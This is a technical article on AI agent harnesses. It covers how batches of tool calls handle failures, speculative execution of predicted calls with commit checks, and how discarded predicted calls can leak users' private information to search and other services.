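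Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, runs the calls in a batch concurrently by default. Its documentation describes how a developer's program can cancel a batch, but doesn't describe any automatic cancellation when one call fails, so the remaining calls presumably run to the end. Developers can choose sequential execution when one call relies on a side effect of another, as in the documentation's example of taking a screenshot and then emailing it. Even then, the model writes the email call before the screenshot exists, so the file's location must be known in advance.

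No single rule suits every batch:

| Rule when a call fails | Five edits to different files, and the second fails | Book room 4, then cancel room 2, and the booking fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel all other calls | Up to four needless retries | Room 2 is safe if the cancellation has not run yet |
| Keep earlier calls, drop later ones | Three needless retries | Room 2 is safe |
| Let every call finish | No needless retries | The user has no room |

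Ideally, the harness would cancel only the calls that depend on the failed one, as Feng and colleagues do, but nothing in these two calls shows that the cancellation call depends on the booking call.

Without that knowledge, the harness can choose which calls to run based on how much harm a mistake would do. Needlessly repeating an edit takes a few seconds, while wrongly cancelling a room may leave the user without one. It is therefore reasonable, after a failure, to let the remaining reads finish and hold back consequential actions that are hard to undo.

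When one call in a batch fails, whether to run the remaining calls should depend on what they do, not on which call failed. Suppose an agent sends two calls in one batch, one to list a backup folder and one to delete the original files. If the backup folder doesn't exist, the listing fails. Although the listing is read-only, its failure is a strong reason not to run the deletion.

An error is also a poor guide to what a search found. Many search commands report an empty result with the same kind of code as a failure, and until May 2026 Claude Code treated empty results from some of them, including `git grep`, as failures. Suppose an agent batches such a search, for uses of the old style sheet, with a command to delete it, and the harness cancels the rest of a batch after any failure. The harness then blocks the deletion when nothing uses the style sheet, because the empty search counts as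 a failure, and allows it when the style sheet is still in use.

After a failure, the model also needs to know which calls took effect. Anthropic requires one result for every call, so a harness can mark each one as completed, failed or not executed. But a call that stops partway fits none of these. In Strands, a concurrent call that is already running stops early only if the tool checks for a cancellation request, and by then it may have done part of its work. By contrast, Smith and Pleszkun's third condition requires that an instruction has either completed or not started. If the harness stops an agent's command while it is copying 100 files, the model has to look in the folder before deciding what to do next.

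## Systems that run predicted tool calls and hold back their effects

A harness can also save time with speculative calls, which it runs before the model issues them. They handle control dependence in a way that a batch can't. Suppose the harness predicts that the agent will cancel room 2, but the check on room 4 then returns "occupied". Given that result, the model doesn't issue the cancellation, so the harness discards its prediction. Discarding it protects the user only if the harness can still undo or withhold the cancellation, so the main question for these systems is which calls they run before the model issues them.

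### Why batching leaves most of the waiting

Yu and colleagues analysed 212 published runs of Claude and Codex agents on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks such as building a copy of the chat program Slack. An average run had 242 turns and 266 tool calls, and spent 9,315 seconds (over two and a half hours) in tools. Fewer than 10% of turns contained two or more calls, and batching saved 54 seconds.

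A coding agent usually has to read one result before it can choose its next step, but an observer can often guess that step. For example, the agent will probably run the tests after an edit. Calls also depend on each other less than their order suggests. In one sequence of six calls from a Slack task, the longest chain of dependent calls was only four calls long.

*AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the 17% of calls lasting at least a second took 97% of all tool time on a set of command-line tasks. A harness that correctly predicted only those calls would hide nearly all the waiting for tools.

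### From a guess to a committed result

TomasuLLM, the system that Yu and colleagues built, works like this:

1. While the current call is running, a small model trained on earlier runs drafts the agent's next call.
2. Another model predicts what the drafted call will return, so that the small model can draft the call after that. A chain can be up to six calls long.
3. The harness runs each drafted call in a private copy of the workspace.
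4. A tracing program records every file that the call read or changed, and every file that it looked for and didn't find.
5. The main model reads the real results of all earlier calls and asks for its next call.
6. If the draft matches and passes the other checks, the harness applies its changes to the real workspace and gives the model its result. Otherwise, it discards the copy and runs the requested call normally.

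The harness commits results in the order in which the main model asks for them, like a processor with a reorder buffer. Before each commit, it checks that:

- the main model has asked for exactly this call, with the same arguments
- the files that the call read haven't changed, and the files that it failed to find still don't exist
- the recorded result is intact, apart from details such as running time that the harness removes
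- the call's changes can still be applied to the real workspace.

The check for missing files matters because an early call may look for a settings file, find none, and use default values. If the agent then creates that file, the early result is out of date even though none of the files the call read have changed.

The main model never sees a predicted result. Often the predicted result is wrong but the early call itself passes its checks. The harness then keeps the call and discards only the later drafts that relied on the predicted result. The small model's first guess at the next call was right 46% of the time, and the predicted results were right 65% of the time. No chain committed more than four calls.

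### A stale read and a test that had to wait

In one of the Slack runs, the harness ran a syntax check on a copy of `src/logic.js` before the main model requested it. The model then edited the file. When it requested the check, the file no longer matched the version the harness had recorded, so the harness discarded the early result and checked the new code. Without this comparison, the agent would have received a valid report on the old code.

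A test in the same run needed different treatment because it used a running server. The server would keep executing its old code until it restarted, so copying the changed files was not enough. The harness prepared the copy in advance but started the test only after the real restart had committed.

A drafted call can run at once if everything it reads already exists, but has to wait if an earlier call has yet to produce something it needs. Yu and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. A harness that never waited rejected 10.6 results per task because the server had since restarted, compared with 1.1 under the normal rule, and took 17% longer. A harness that waited whenever a pending change might affect a call took 47% longer. Neither accepted a wrong result, because both kept the same checks before committing. The waiting rule therefore affects how much time the system saves,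 but not whether its results are correct.

A more complete copy of the workspace would allow more calls to run early. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training agents that copies the whole workspace, including running programs and their memory. In principle, a harness like this could restart the copied server and test it there. But restoring a local workspace can't undo effects on outside services.

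### Calls that never run early

TomasuLLM never runs the following calls before the main model asks for them:

- edits drafted by the small model, because their content depends on what the main model has read
- restarts of a shared server, checkpoints and final submissions
- messages sent over a network and calls to remote services
- commands whose reads or changes the tracer can't fully capture
- calls to any type of tool that the developer hasn't registered.

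The harness can still run a call early after an edit by the main model, since that edit has real content.

Because of these limits, TomasuLLM would not help the office agent. The calendar is a remote service, so the harness would not run even the harmless check on room 4 until the model requested it.

### How much time this saves

Yu and colleagues compared TomasuLLM with the same agent making its calls in the ordinary way:

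| Tasks | Share of ordinary running time spent in tools | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from SWE-bench Verified | 35% | 1.31 times |
| 28 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40% | 1.35 times |
| 18 from SWE-Marathon | 24% | 1.27 times |

(Seven of the SWE-Marathon tasks hit a six-hour limit. For these, the researchers compared how long each system took to complete the same number of calls.)

A speedup of 1.27 to 1.35 times means that a task takes 21% to 26% less time. The gain varied widely between tasks because the harness can hide only the time spent in tools. If tools take a fraction $f$ of the total, the speedup can't exceed

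$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

TomasuLLM reached a 1.03x speedup out of a possible 1.04x in a task where tools took 3.6% of the time, and 2.07x out of a possible 3.84x where they took 74%.

More than half of the gain on SWE-Marathon didn't require long chains or early changes to files. A simpler system, which predicted only the next call and ran it only if it had no side effects, reached 1.16 times. (Yu and colleagues wrote their own version of this system because the original code wasn't available.)

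The predictions also use a lot of computing power. For every 1,640 seconds the main model spent writing, the drafting models used another 1,480 seconds of GPU time, and the tools used 56% more processor time. That is reasonable if a person is waiting for the answer, but a company running many agents overnight might do better to use the hardware for another agent.

### What the audit could miss

Yu and colleagues checked whether the harness had ever committed a result that it should have rejected. They sampled one call in ten from the SWE-Marathon runs, which gave them 4,010 records of commit checks, and found no false acceptances. The harness had correctly rejected 2% of the early test runs and 1% of the read-only shell commands, and had run them again.

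The tests also included 20 hidden dependencies, built into the tools to check whether the system would detect them. In some, a folder was renamed after the early run. In others, the result depended on the time of day or on data outside the traced processes. The system rejected or delayed each of the 20 calls, or refused to run it early.

With no errors in 4,010 records, the true error rate is probably below 0.075% (the 95% upper confidence limit, roughly 3 / 4,010). A run that reused 2,000 early results could still contain one or two wrong ones. This calculation treats the records as independent, but they come from only 18 tasks, and one overlooked dependence could affect many calls in the same task. Catching 20 out of 20 faults is also consistent with missing up to 14% of such faults, and the researchers could test only the kinds of fault they had thought of.

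The checks also assume that a call's result depends only on what the tracer recorded. The tracer covers the local processes that a command starts, but not the inside of a database service, a multi-process browser or a remote server. The harness is not supposed to run calls early if they depend on these. If a developer doesn't notice that a test queries a shared database, and another program changes the data after the early run, the test's files will still match and the harness will accept an outdated result. An audit of the same records would presumably miss the error too.

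The agent solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks both with and without TomasuLLM. The uncertainty was ±4.3 percentage points, so this independent evidence rules out a large loss of quality but not occasional errors.

### What other designs allow to run early

AOSPEC also runs file-changing commands early, in isolated copies of the file system, but it doesn't track which files each command uses. It keeps an early result only if the model makes exactly the same call and the whole file system still matches the copy's starting state. This is simpler than tracking files but discards more work. For example, if the agent edits a help file after the harness has started the tests, AOSPEC discards the test run, while TomasuLLM keeps it as long as the tests didn't read the help file.

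AOSPEC's simple check makes it easier to predict calls further ahead. Chen and colleagues found that a model predicted the next call correctly 20.9% of the time, but the next five calls in a row only 1.2% of the time. AOSPEC therefore predicts one slow call several steps ahead, without predicting the calls in between. If those calls only read, they leave the file system unchanged and the early result remains usable.

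The system also predicts the results of slow calls and lets the main model continue from them. If the real result differs by even one character, the system discards everything the model wrote based on the prediction. Together, these methods reduced the average running time by 11.8% to 32.5%, with the largest savings for the models that write fastest. Chen and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded runs, so the savings might differ for live agents.

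*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applies prediction to more than coding. A fast model guesses the current call's result, which can include a person's reply, and the harness starts the call that would follow. In chess games between two agents, the model made three guesses per move. One of them matched the opponent's move 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time. In simulated customer service, models correctly predicted 22% to 38% of the calls that the customer's next message would require. The basic version looks only one call ahead, so even perfect guesses would save at most half the time.

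The design allows early calls only if they have no effects visible from outside or if the harness can reverse them. Ye and colleagues count a refund or a replacement as a reversal, which is weaker protection than discarding a private copy. A refund returns the money, but the customer may already have received a confirmation, and the shop may have packed the order.

In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an agent to predict its own next tool call, on the grounds that a separate model often predicts a different call from the one the agent makes. They cut off one of the agent's runs just before a tool call and reward the agent for predicting that call. They alternate these updates with ordinary training on the tasks.

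For the small model Qwen3-4B, the share of exact predictions averaged 29.1% before any training, 44.1% after it had imitated examples, and 61.2% after the reinforcement learning. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 48.9% after imitation and 66.3% after reinforcement learning. The agents' success on the tasks stayed about the same or rose slightly. However, the harness can't use every correct prediction. Ji and colleagues assume that early calls have no external effects, but their tests included airline and retail tasks in which agents also change records, so the harness still has to wait before running a correctly predicted cancellation.

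Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, have a small model do most of the work. It runs lookups immediately but stops at the first call that would change something. A stronger model then reviews the steps so far and either approves that call or replaces it. The system succeeded on 86.0% of airline tasks and 87.7% of retail tasks, compared with 86.0% and 88.6% for the strong model alone, and took about half as long.

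The strong model approves any step it rates as valid, even one it would not have chosen, so the outcome can differ from that of the strong model alone. On a set of business workflows, success fell from 15.2% to 10.5%. The system also sends most replies to the user without review, even though it can't take back a promise once the user has read it.

| System | What can run before approval | When the harness keeps it |
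|---|---|---|
| TomasuLLM (Yu and colleagues) | Traceable local commands, in a private copy | The model asks for the same call, and nothing the call depended on has changed |
| AOSPEC (Chen and colleagues) | Local commands, in a private copy | The model asks for the same call, and the file system is unchanged |
| Speculative Actions (Ye and colleagues) | Calls without outside effects, or with effects that the harness can reverse | The real next call matches |
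| Self-predicting agent (Ji and colleagues) | Calls that change nothing outside | The agent makes the same call |
| Small model with a reviewer (Wang and colleagues) | Lookups | The strong model finds no invalid step, or the draft contains only lookups |

### Why high confidence is not enough

A developer might allow an irreversible call to run early if the harness is very confident in its prediction. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a system that stores each user's past tool calls. When a new request resembles an old one, the system offers the old call as a draft, which speeds up the model's writing. A wrong draft only wastes a little time, unless the harness runs it before the model confirms it.

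To measure that risk, the researchers simulated streams of 400 calls, of which 45% went to tools with irreversible effects, such as transferring money or deleting data. The draft was always the user's last call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user now meant a different account or file. They gave each dangerous tool a severity score from 1 to 10 and compared three rules:

| Rule | Wrong irreversible actions | Total severity | Early runs that did no irreversible harm |
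|---|---|---|---|
| Run every draft early | 124 | 800 | 255 |
| Run an irreversible draft only if the requests are similar enough (0.7 or more) | 40 | 255 | 244 |
| Never run an irreversible draft early | 0 | 0 | 214 |

The similarity rule was less safe than the drop from 124 to 40 suggests. It allowed 30 correct irreversible calls (244 minus 214) and 40 wrong ones, so 57% of the irreversible calls that passed the threshold were wrong. The simulation made wrong drafts very common, and the share of wrong calls would be lower for users who repeat themselves more.

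A higher threshold wouldn't solve the problem. When Song and colleagues replayed requests from a public benchmark, some wrong drafts had a similarity of 0.9995, and a threshold of 0.9 would still have let through 33% to 60% of the wrong ones. "Cancel my two o'clock with Dana" and "Cancel my three o'clock with Dana" differ by only one word, but that word determines which meeting the agent cancels.

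A better measure of confidence would reduce these errors, but it would have to be extremely accurate. Running a one-second cancellation early saves the user at most one second, worth about 1.7 cents at 60 dollars an hour. If a wrong cancellation costs 50 dollars, then under the earlier rule for waiting, the harness should cancel early only when the probability of being right is above 99.97%. The best average in the study by Ji and colleagues was 66.3%.

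*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) applies a separate test before considering probabilities. A call can run early only if it has no side effects, if the corrected call would overwrite its effect, or if the harness can hold the effect back until it has checked the guess. A call that immediately sends an email or charges a card fails this test, however likely the guess is to be correct. Adding the possible damage to the calculation instead would make the answer depend on very small probabilities that developers can rarely estimate.

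A predicted call can be unsafe to run early even if it is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Song and colleagues point out that deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but the file is still lost if it was the wrong one. Similarly, an idempotency key prevents a second payment but not a payment to the wrong person.

### Labels that have to be right

The third rule scores perfectly by definition, because a harness that never runs irreversible calls early can't cause this kind of harm. The simulation is more useful for showing how many calls the rule delays. In each stream of 400 calls, the harness correctly predicted about 41 irreversible calls but ran them only after the model had confirmed them.

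The score also depends on which tools are labelled safe. The simulation had 14 dangerous tools. If a developer had labelled one of them as safe, the harness would have run every drafted call to that tool early, causing about nine wrong actions per stream (assuming the 124 errors were spread evenly across the 14 tools).

Some tools are safe in some calls and unsafe in others. A shell tool can list a folder or erase it, so the developer has to label the whole tool unsafe or have the harness judge each command. Song and colleagues suggest judging individual calls in such cases. TomasuLLM relies less on labels for local commands because it traces what each command did inside the copy. It also treats an unknown type of tool as unsafe, so a forgotten label causes a delay but no harm.

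### Running early and committing early

The difference between running a call early and committing it early is clearest in an experiment where Ye and colleagues deliberately did both. Every second, a fast model changed the setting that controls how a live Linux system divides processor time between programs. A slower, more careful model replaced the fast model's choice every 10 to 15 seconds. Together they found the best setting in 10 to 15 seconds, compared with about 200 seconds for the slow model alone.

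The fast model's guesses took real effect before anyone had confirmed them. This was reasonable because a bad guess slowed the computer for only a few seconds and the next choice replaced it completely, whereas cancelling room 2 can't be undone as quickly or completely.

Early commits can also happen by accident. Wang and colleagues adapted the customer service code released by Ye and colleagues. In the adapted version, a small model guessed the customer's next message, and a strong model acted on the guess. The strong model's calls ran on the live records, with no filter for calls that change data, and the harness added the results to the conversation without checking the guess. This version succeeded on 72.0% of airline tasks and 48.5% of retail tasks, compared with 86.0% and 88.6% for the strong model working normally.

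Wang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause. The unwanted changes may have been responsible, or the extra results may have led the model to make mistakes. The figures apply to the released code, not the paper's design, which requires both safeguards. They show that a developer has to check what the harness actually runs.

If the harness keeps the effects private, its predictions don't need to be very accurate. Yu and colleagues estimate that TomasuLLM breaks even when about 20% of its early calls pass the checks, although they had to extrapolate from four versions of the drafting model. The threshold for committing the cancellation early was 99.97%.

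This protection depends on the model confirming the call after it has read the earlier results. *ETA* (2026) points out that once a harness hides the wait for tool results, the largest remaining delay is the reasoning that continues after the early result has arrived. Cutting that reasoning short may do little harm for a lookup, but for a cancellation the model may be using that time to decide whether to make the call at all.

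Holding back predicted calls also doesn't correct the model's own premature decisions. If the main model requests the check on room 4 and the cancellation of room 2 in the same batch, a harness that waits only for a request will run both. The harness could treat the cancellation like one of its own predictions and run it only if the model requests it again after receiving the check's result. That would add a turn, or about five seconds with the timings assumed earlier.

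## What a discarded call still reveals

When a harness discards a predicted call, it can delete the result and the private copy of the workspace. But if the call was a web search, the search company has already received the query. Processors have a similar problem, which their designers overlooked for decades.

### Traces of discarded work in processors

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that a processor's wrong guesses can have security implications even though the processor undoes the work it did on them. Designers had assumed that undoing the work prevented this.

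The processor restores its registers but not its cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. Data that the discarded work loaded into the cache can stay there, which makes later reads of it faster. Another program can measure these timing differences and infer something about the data involved. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated such leaks on processors from several manufacturers.

In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds of state. The official state is what a program is supposed to see, such as registers and memory. The hidden state includes the cache and the records the processor uses to guess branches. A processor counts as correct if its official state is right, but many hidden states can correspond to the same official state. A correct processor can therefore still leak information through its hidden state, which is why Mcilroy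 and colleagues call Spectre a design flaw rather than a bug.

Earlier timing attacks revealed only data that a program had legitimately processed, so developers could focus on protecting sensitive code such as encryption. Spectre can leak information from computations that should never have happened, including data that the program wasn't using. Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, knew of no comprehensive software fix.

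### The lease example

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Tool Calls*, describe a similar leak in agents. In their example, a user asks, "What's the penalty for breaking my lease early?" While the model is still deciding what to do, the harness sends three predicted calls:

| Sent after | Query | Recipient | Used in the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | "tenant rights lease termination penalty" | Search company | Yes |
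| 0.15 s | "available apartments near me" | Search company | No |
| 0.25 s | "current personal loan rates" | Loan-rates service | No |

The user sees an ordinary answer about tenancy law. But the search company now has a query suggesting that the user wants to move, and the loan service has one suggesting that the user needs money, though the user mentioned neither. Mohammadi and colleagues use the term "ghost tool call" for a predicted call that the agent abandons but an outsider can observe.

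To define what such calls reveal, let the issued trace $S$ be the ordered list of all calls that the harness sent, and the committed trace $C$ the part that the agent ended up using. For an observer $i$, $O_i(S)$ is what that observer records. $O_i(C)$ is what the observer would have recorded if the harness had sent only the committed calls from the start. The difference is

$$\Delta_i = O_i(S) \setminus O_i(C).$$

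This difference is the apartment search for the search company and the query about loan rates for the loan service. If the search company records times, the difference also includes how much earlier the tenancy search arrived than it would have without the guess.

The destination of a call can also be revealing. A request to a collection of cancer documents suggests something about the user even if the query is empty.

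### Why cleaning up and read-only limits don't help

The first of Mohammadi and colleagues' two propositions is that if an observer keeps records outside the harness's control, nothing the harness does after the agent has chosen its next step can remove a ghost call from those records. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it matters for harness design because a harness can delay a booking or cancel it later, but can't take back a query that a company has already received. Brave, which sells a search service to developers, keeps query logs for 90 days. Enterprise customers can choose zero retention, but Brave still receives their queries.

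A read-only call changes nothing on the other side, but it still discloses information because the caller has to tell the service what it wants. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs entirely on the user's own device. If the user asks about the weather at "my doctor's office", the agent sends the office's exact coordinates to an outside company before it gets any answer.

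A read-only call can reveal what a user said even if its result is discarded, though developers often treat such calls as safe to run early. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang et al., 2026) describes a system for voice assistants that starts calling tools while the user is still speaking. It runs read-only tools early but holds back tools that change something until the user has finished and the model has settled its plan. Suppose a user says, "Find me a divorce lawyer, no, sorry, a property lawyer." The harness can discard the result of the first search, but the search company may already have a query about divorce.

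The web has the same convention. MDN's developer reference page *Safe (HTTP Methods)* defines a request as safe if it doesn't alter the state of the server. It says browsers can therefore fetch pages in advance "without risk", even though servers may log the requests. Such requests don't risk damaging the server, but they can still compromise the user's privacy.

A harness needs to check both whether a tool changes anything and who receives the call. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has a separate label for each. The read-only label covers only whether the tool modifies its environment, and a program may use it to skip asking the user for confirmation. The other marks tools that interact with outside entities. TomasuLLM never sends predicted calls over a network, so it avoids ghost calls to outside services.

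### Guessing the secret from the calls

Mohammadi and colleagues tested how much predicted calls reveal in 30 tasks on sensitive subjects such as health, employment and debt. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, acting as the adversary, what the tool providers would record and asked it to pick each task's hidden label from a list of 30. Guessing would be right 3.3% of the time.

Across their experiments, they compared twelve policies. Two were the extremes, no speculation and unrestricted speculation. The others were:

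- running only read-only tools early
- allowing only approved tools
- cleaning the record after the agent had chosen its next step
- removing personal details, such as names, from the text before sending it
- rewriting sensitive queries in general terms
- sending the call to a local substitute instead of the outside provider
- holding back guesses in which the planner had little confidence
- blocking calls that contained data from sensitive sources (two versions)
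- refusing every call labelled sensitive.

In the first experiment, the researchers fixed the calls that the agent would end up using, so that only the abandoned calls differed. In the second, a language model made both the guesses and the final plan. The table shows how often the adversary found the label, over three runs of each task:

| Policy | Fixed plan | Live planner |
|---|---|---|
| No speculation | 44% | 34% |
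| Unrestricted speculation | 97% | 49% |
| Read-only tools only | 97% | 49% |
| Record cleaned afterwards | 97% | 50% |
| Queries rewritten | 53% | 4% |
| Local substitute | 42% | 0% |

With the fixed plan, speculation raised the number of calls per task from about one to four and the adversary's success rate from 44% to 97%. The read-only rule blocked none of these calls because all five tools in the test only retrieved information.

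Removing personal details before sending also did little: the adversary still succeeded 47% of the time with the live planner. A query like "available apartments near me" contains no name or phone number to remove. In a smaller test, the adversary found the label in all nine tasks from the queries and tool names, in five from the destinations and tool names, and in three from the tool names alone.

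The increase from speculation is less certain with a live planner. Each figure in that column comes from 90 runs, so 34% and 49% each have a margin of error of about ten points. In a larger test with 150 tasks and 150 possible labels, the researchers replayed the same guesses under every policy. The adversary succeeded in 8.0% of runs without speculation and 10.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewriting lowered the rate to 2.9%, and the local substitute lowered it to zero. Both drops were much larger than chance would explain.

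With a live planner, these two policies revealed less than an agent that didn't speculate at all, because they also hide calls that the agent goes on to use. If the agent turns out to need a call that went to the local substitute, the prototype reuses the substitute's result and never sends the query to the outside provider. The gap between 49% and 0% therefore overstates the harm from speculation itself. The fixed plan measures that harm better, but its tasks were chosen to be sensitive, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary day's requests would reveal.

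Real observers might also do better than this adversary. A simple statistical classifier trained on labelled examples of the same tasks found the label in 65% of cases across all policies, compared with 33% for Claude Opus 4.7. A search company with years of logs could presumably build something similar.

### What the protections cost

Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the agents' answers on 30 tasks. Agents scored 0.83 without speculation, 0.78 with unrestricted speculation, and 0.79 with either rewritten queries or a local substitute. All twelve policies scored between 0.77 and 0.83, and the differences could be due to chance.

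The protections did not visibly reduce quality, but a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The tools were also simulated. A real local substitute for web search would need its own copy of the relevant information and might give much worse answers.

The time savings were small even without restrictions. In tests with the search engine DuckDuckGo, unrestricted speculation reduced the median time from 8.39 to 7.94 seconds. The median was 8.04 seconds with rewritten queries and 8.45 with a local substitute, which eliminated the gain. On tasks with at least three predicted calls at once, the median saving was 12.3% with unrestricted speculation, 11.3% with rewriting and 9.6% with the substitute.

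Rewriting also conflicts with the usual rule that the model must make exactly the same call. If the harness changes the tenancy search to "housing information" and the model then searches for "tenant rights lease termination penalty", the two don't match. The harness must either accept an answer to a vaguer question or send the real query at that point, which takes as long as not guessing at all. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest the second option as an improvement to the local substitute, since by then the agent has a reason to reveal the query.

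The harness also has to recognise which queries are sensitive. The prototype labelled every query as revealing the user's intent, which matched a stronger model's labels only 31% of the time, so it probably rewrote many harmless queries. A more selective system would miss some sensitive ones. When the researchers relabelled about a fifth of the sensitive queries and destinations as public, a weaker adversary's success rate against rewriting doubled from 2.9% to 5.8%. Its success rate against unrestricted speculation was 11.6%.

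### Whether the user would have searched anyway

Speculation reveals little extra when the agent goes on to use the guess. The provider gets the same query either way, only slightly earlier, and the definition of $\Delta_i$ already excludes such queries, apart from their timing. In another part of the lease example, the harness looks up registered letters in advance, and the user then asks about sending a tracked letter.

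The live planner proposed about eight speculative calls per task, and the agent abandoned 82% of them in the 30-task set and 89% in the 150-task set. A user might have made some of those searches later, but the experiments don't measure this. A user might also decide against a search because it would reveal something.

The objection is stronger as a point about proportion. With the live planner, the adversary found the label in 34% of runs without any speculation, so ordinary searches already revealed a lot. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of leak in agents that combine private company documents with web searches. In one example, an agent searches twice for a supermarket's growth in online traffic in 2020, then searches for something else that involves the figure 15%. Each query looks harmless, but somebody who sees all three can infer that the supermarket's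 online traffic grew by 15%.

Gurung and colleagues trained a small model to avoid such leaks. The share of tasks in which an observer learned something private fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, while the agent's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. Stopping speculation would remove only part of the problem, because the agent's ordinary searches can also leak private information. But queries reveal more in combination, so a discarded call can make those searches more revealing.

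Wrong guesses can do harm too. The loan service can't tell whether the user wanted a loan or the harness guessed so, and it may treat the user as someone short of money. Browsers deal with this better. According to MDN's *Speculation Rules API*, a browser that fetches a page in advance marks the request as a prefetch, so the server can tell it apart from a real visit. The browser currently prefetches a page from another site only if the user has no cookies from that site, so that sites can't track users through pages they may never visit. A harness could likewise mark its guesses and leave out anything that identifies the user, although the query itself may still reveal a lot.

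Whether a guess is worth sending depends on the query. Suppose a correct guess saves the user one second, worth about 1.7 cents at the rate used earlier, and the agent uses 18% of its guesses. Guessing is worthwhile only if an unnecessary query does less than 0.18 × 1.7 / 0.82, or about 0.4 cents, of harm on average. A search for a train timetable is easily under that limit, but many people would pay more than that to keep a search about eviction private.

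### Where the parallel with Spectre fails

In a Spectre attack, the attacker has to work out the secret from differences in timing. With a ghost call, the harness sends the information in plain words to a company that is supposed to receive such queries, so the company only has to read its own logs to learn it.

The kind of leak most like Spectre was weak in these tests. When the adversary saw only the host, port, size and timing of the network traffic, it found the label 4% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. An observer of a shared cache could find the label in all nine tasks if it already knew what to look for, but in none if it had to learn this from other tasks.

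Spectre can expose data that a program merely has in memory, while a ghost call exposes only its destination and what the harness puts in it. This makes ghost calls easier to prevent. The harness handles each outgoing call and can rewrite it or hold it back, whereas a processor's cache is part of the hardware that every program shares.

For this to work, the harness has to check a call before any part of it leaves, including copies for logs and error reports. An adversary who could read only the harness's shortened logs found the label 24% of the time, compared with 26% for the same model with the providers' full view. The company that runs the model may also see the user's question and every predicted call, even if the harness sends none of those calls. Mohammadi and colleagues assume this company is trustworthy, so their protections don't cover it.
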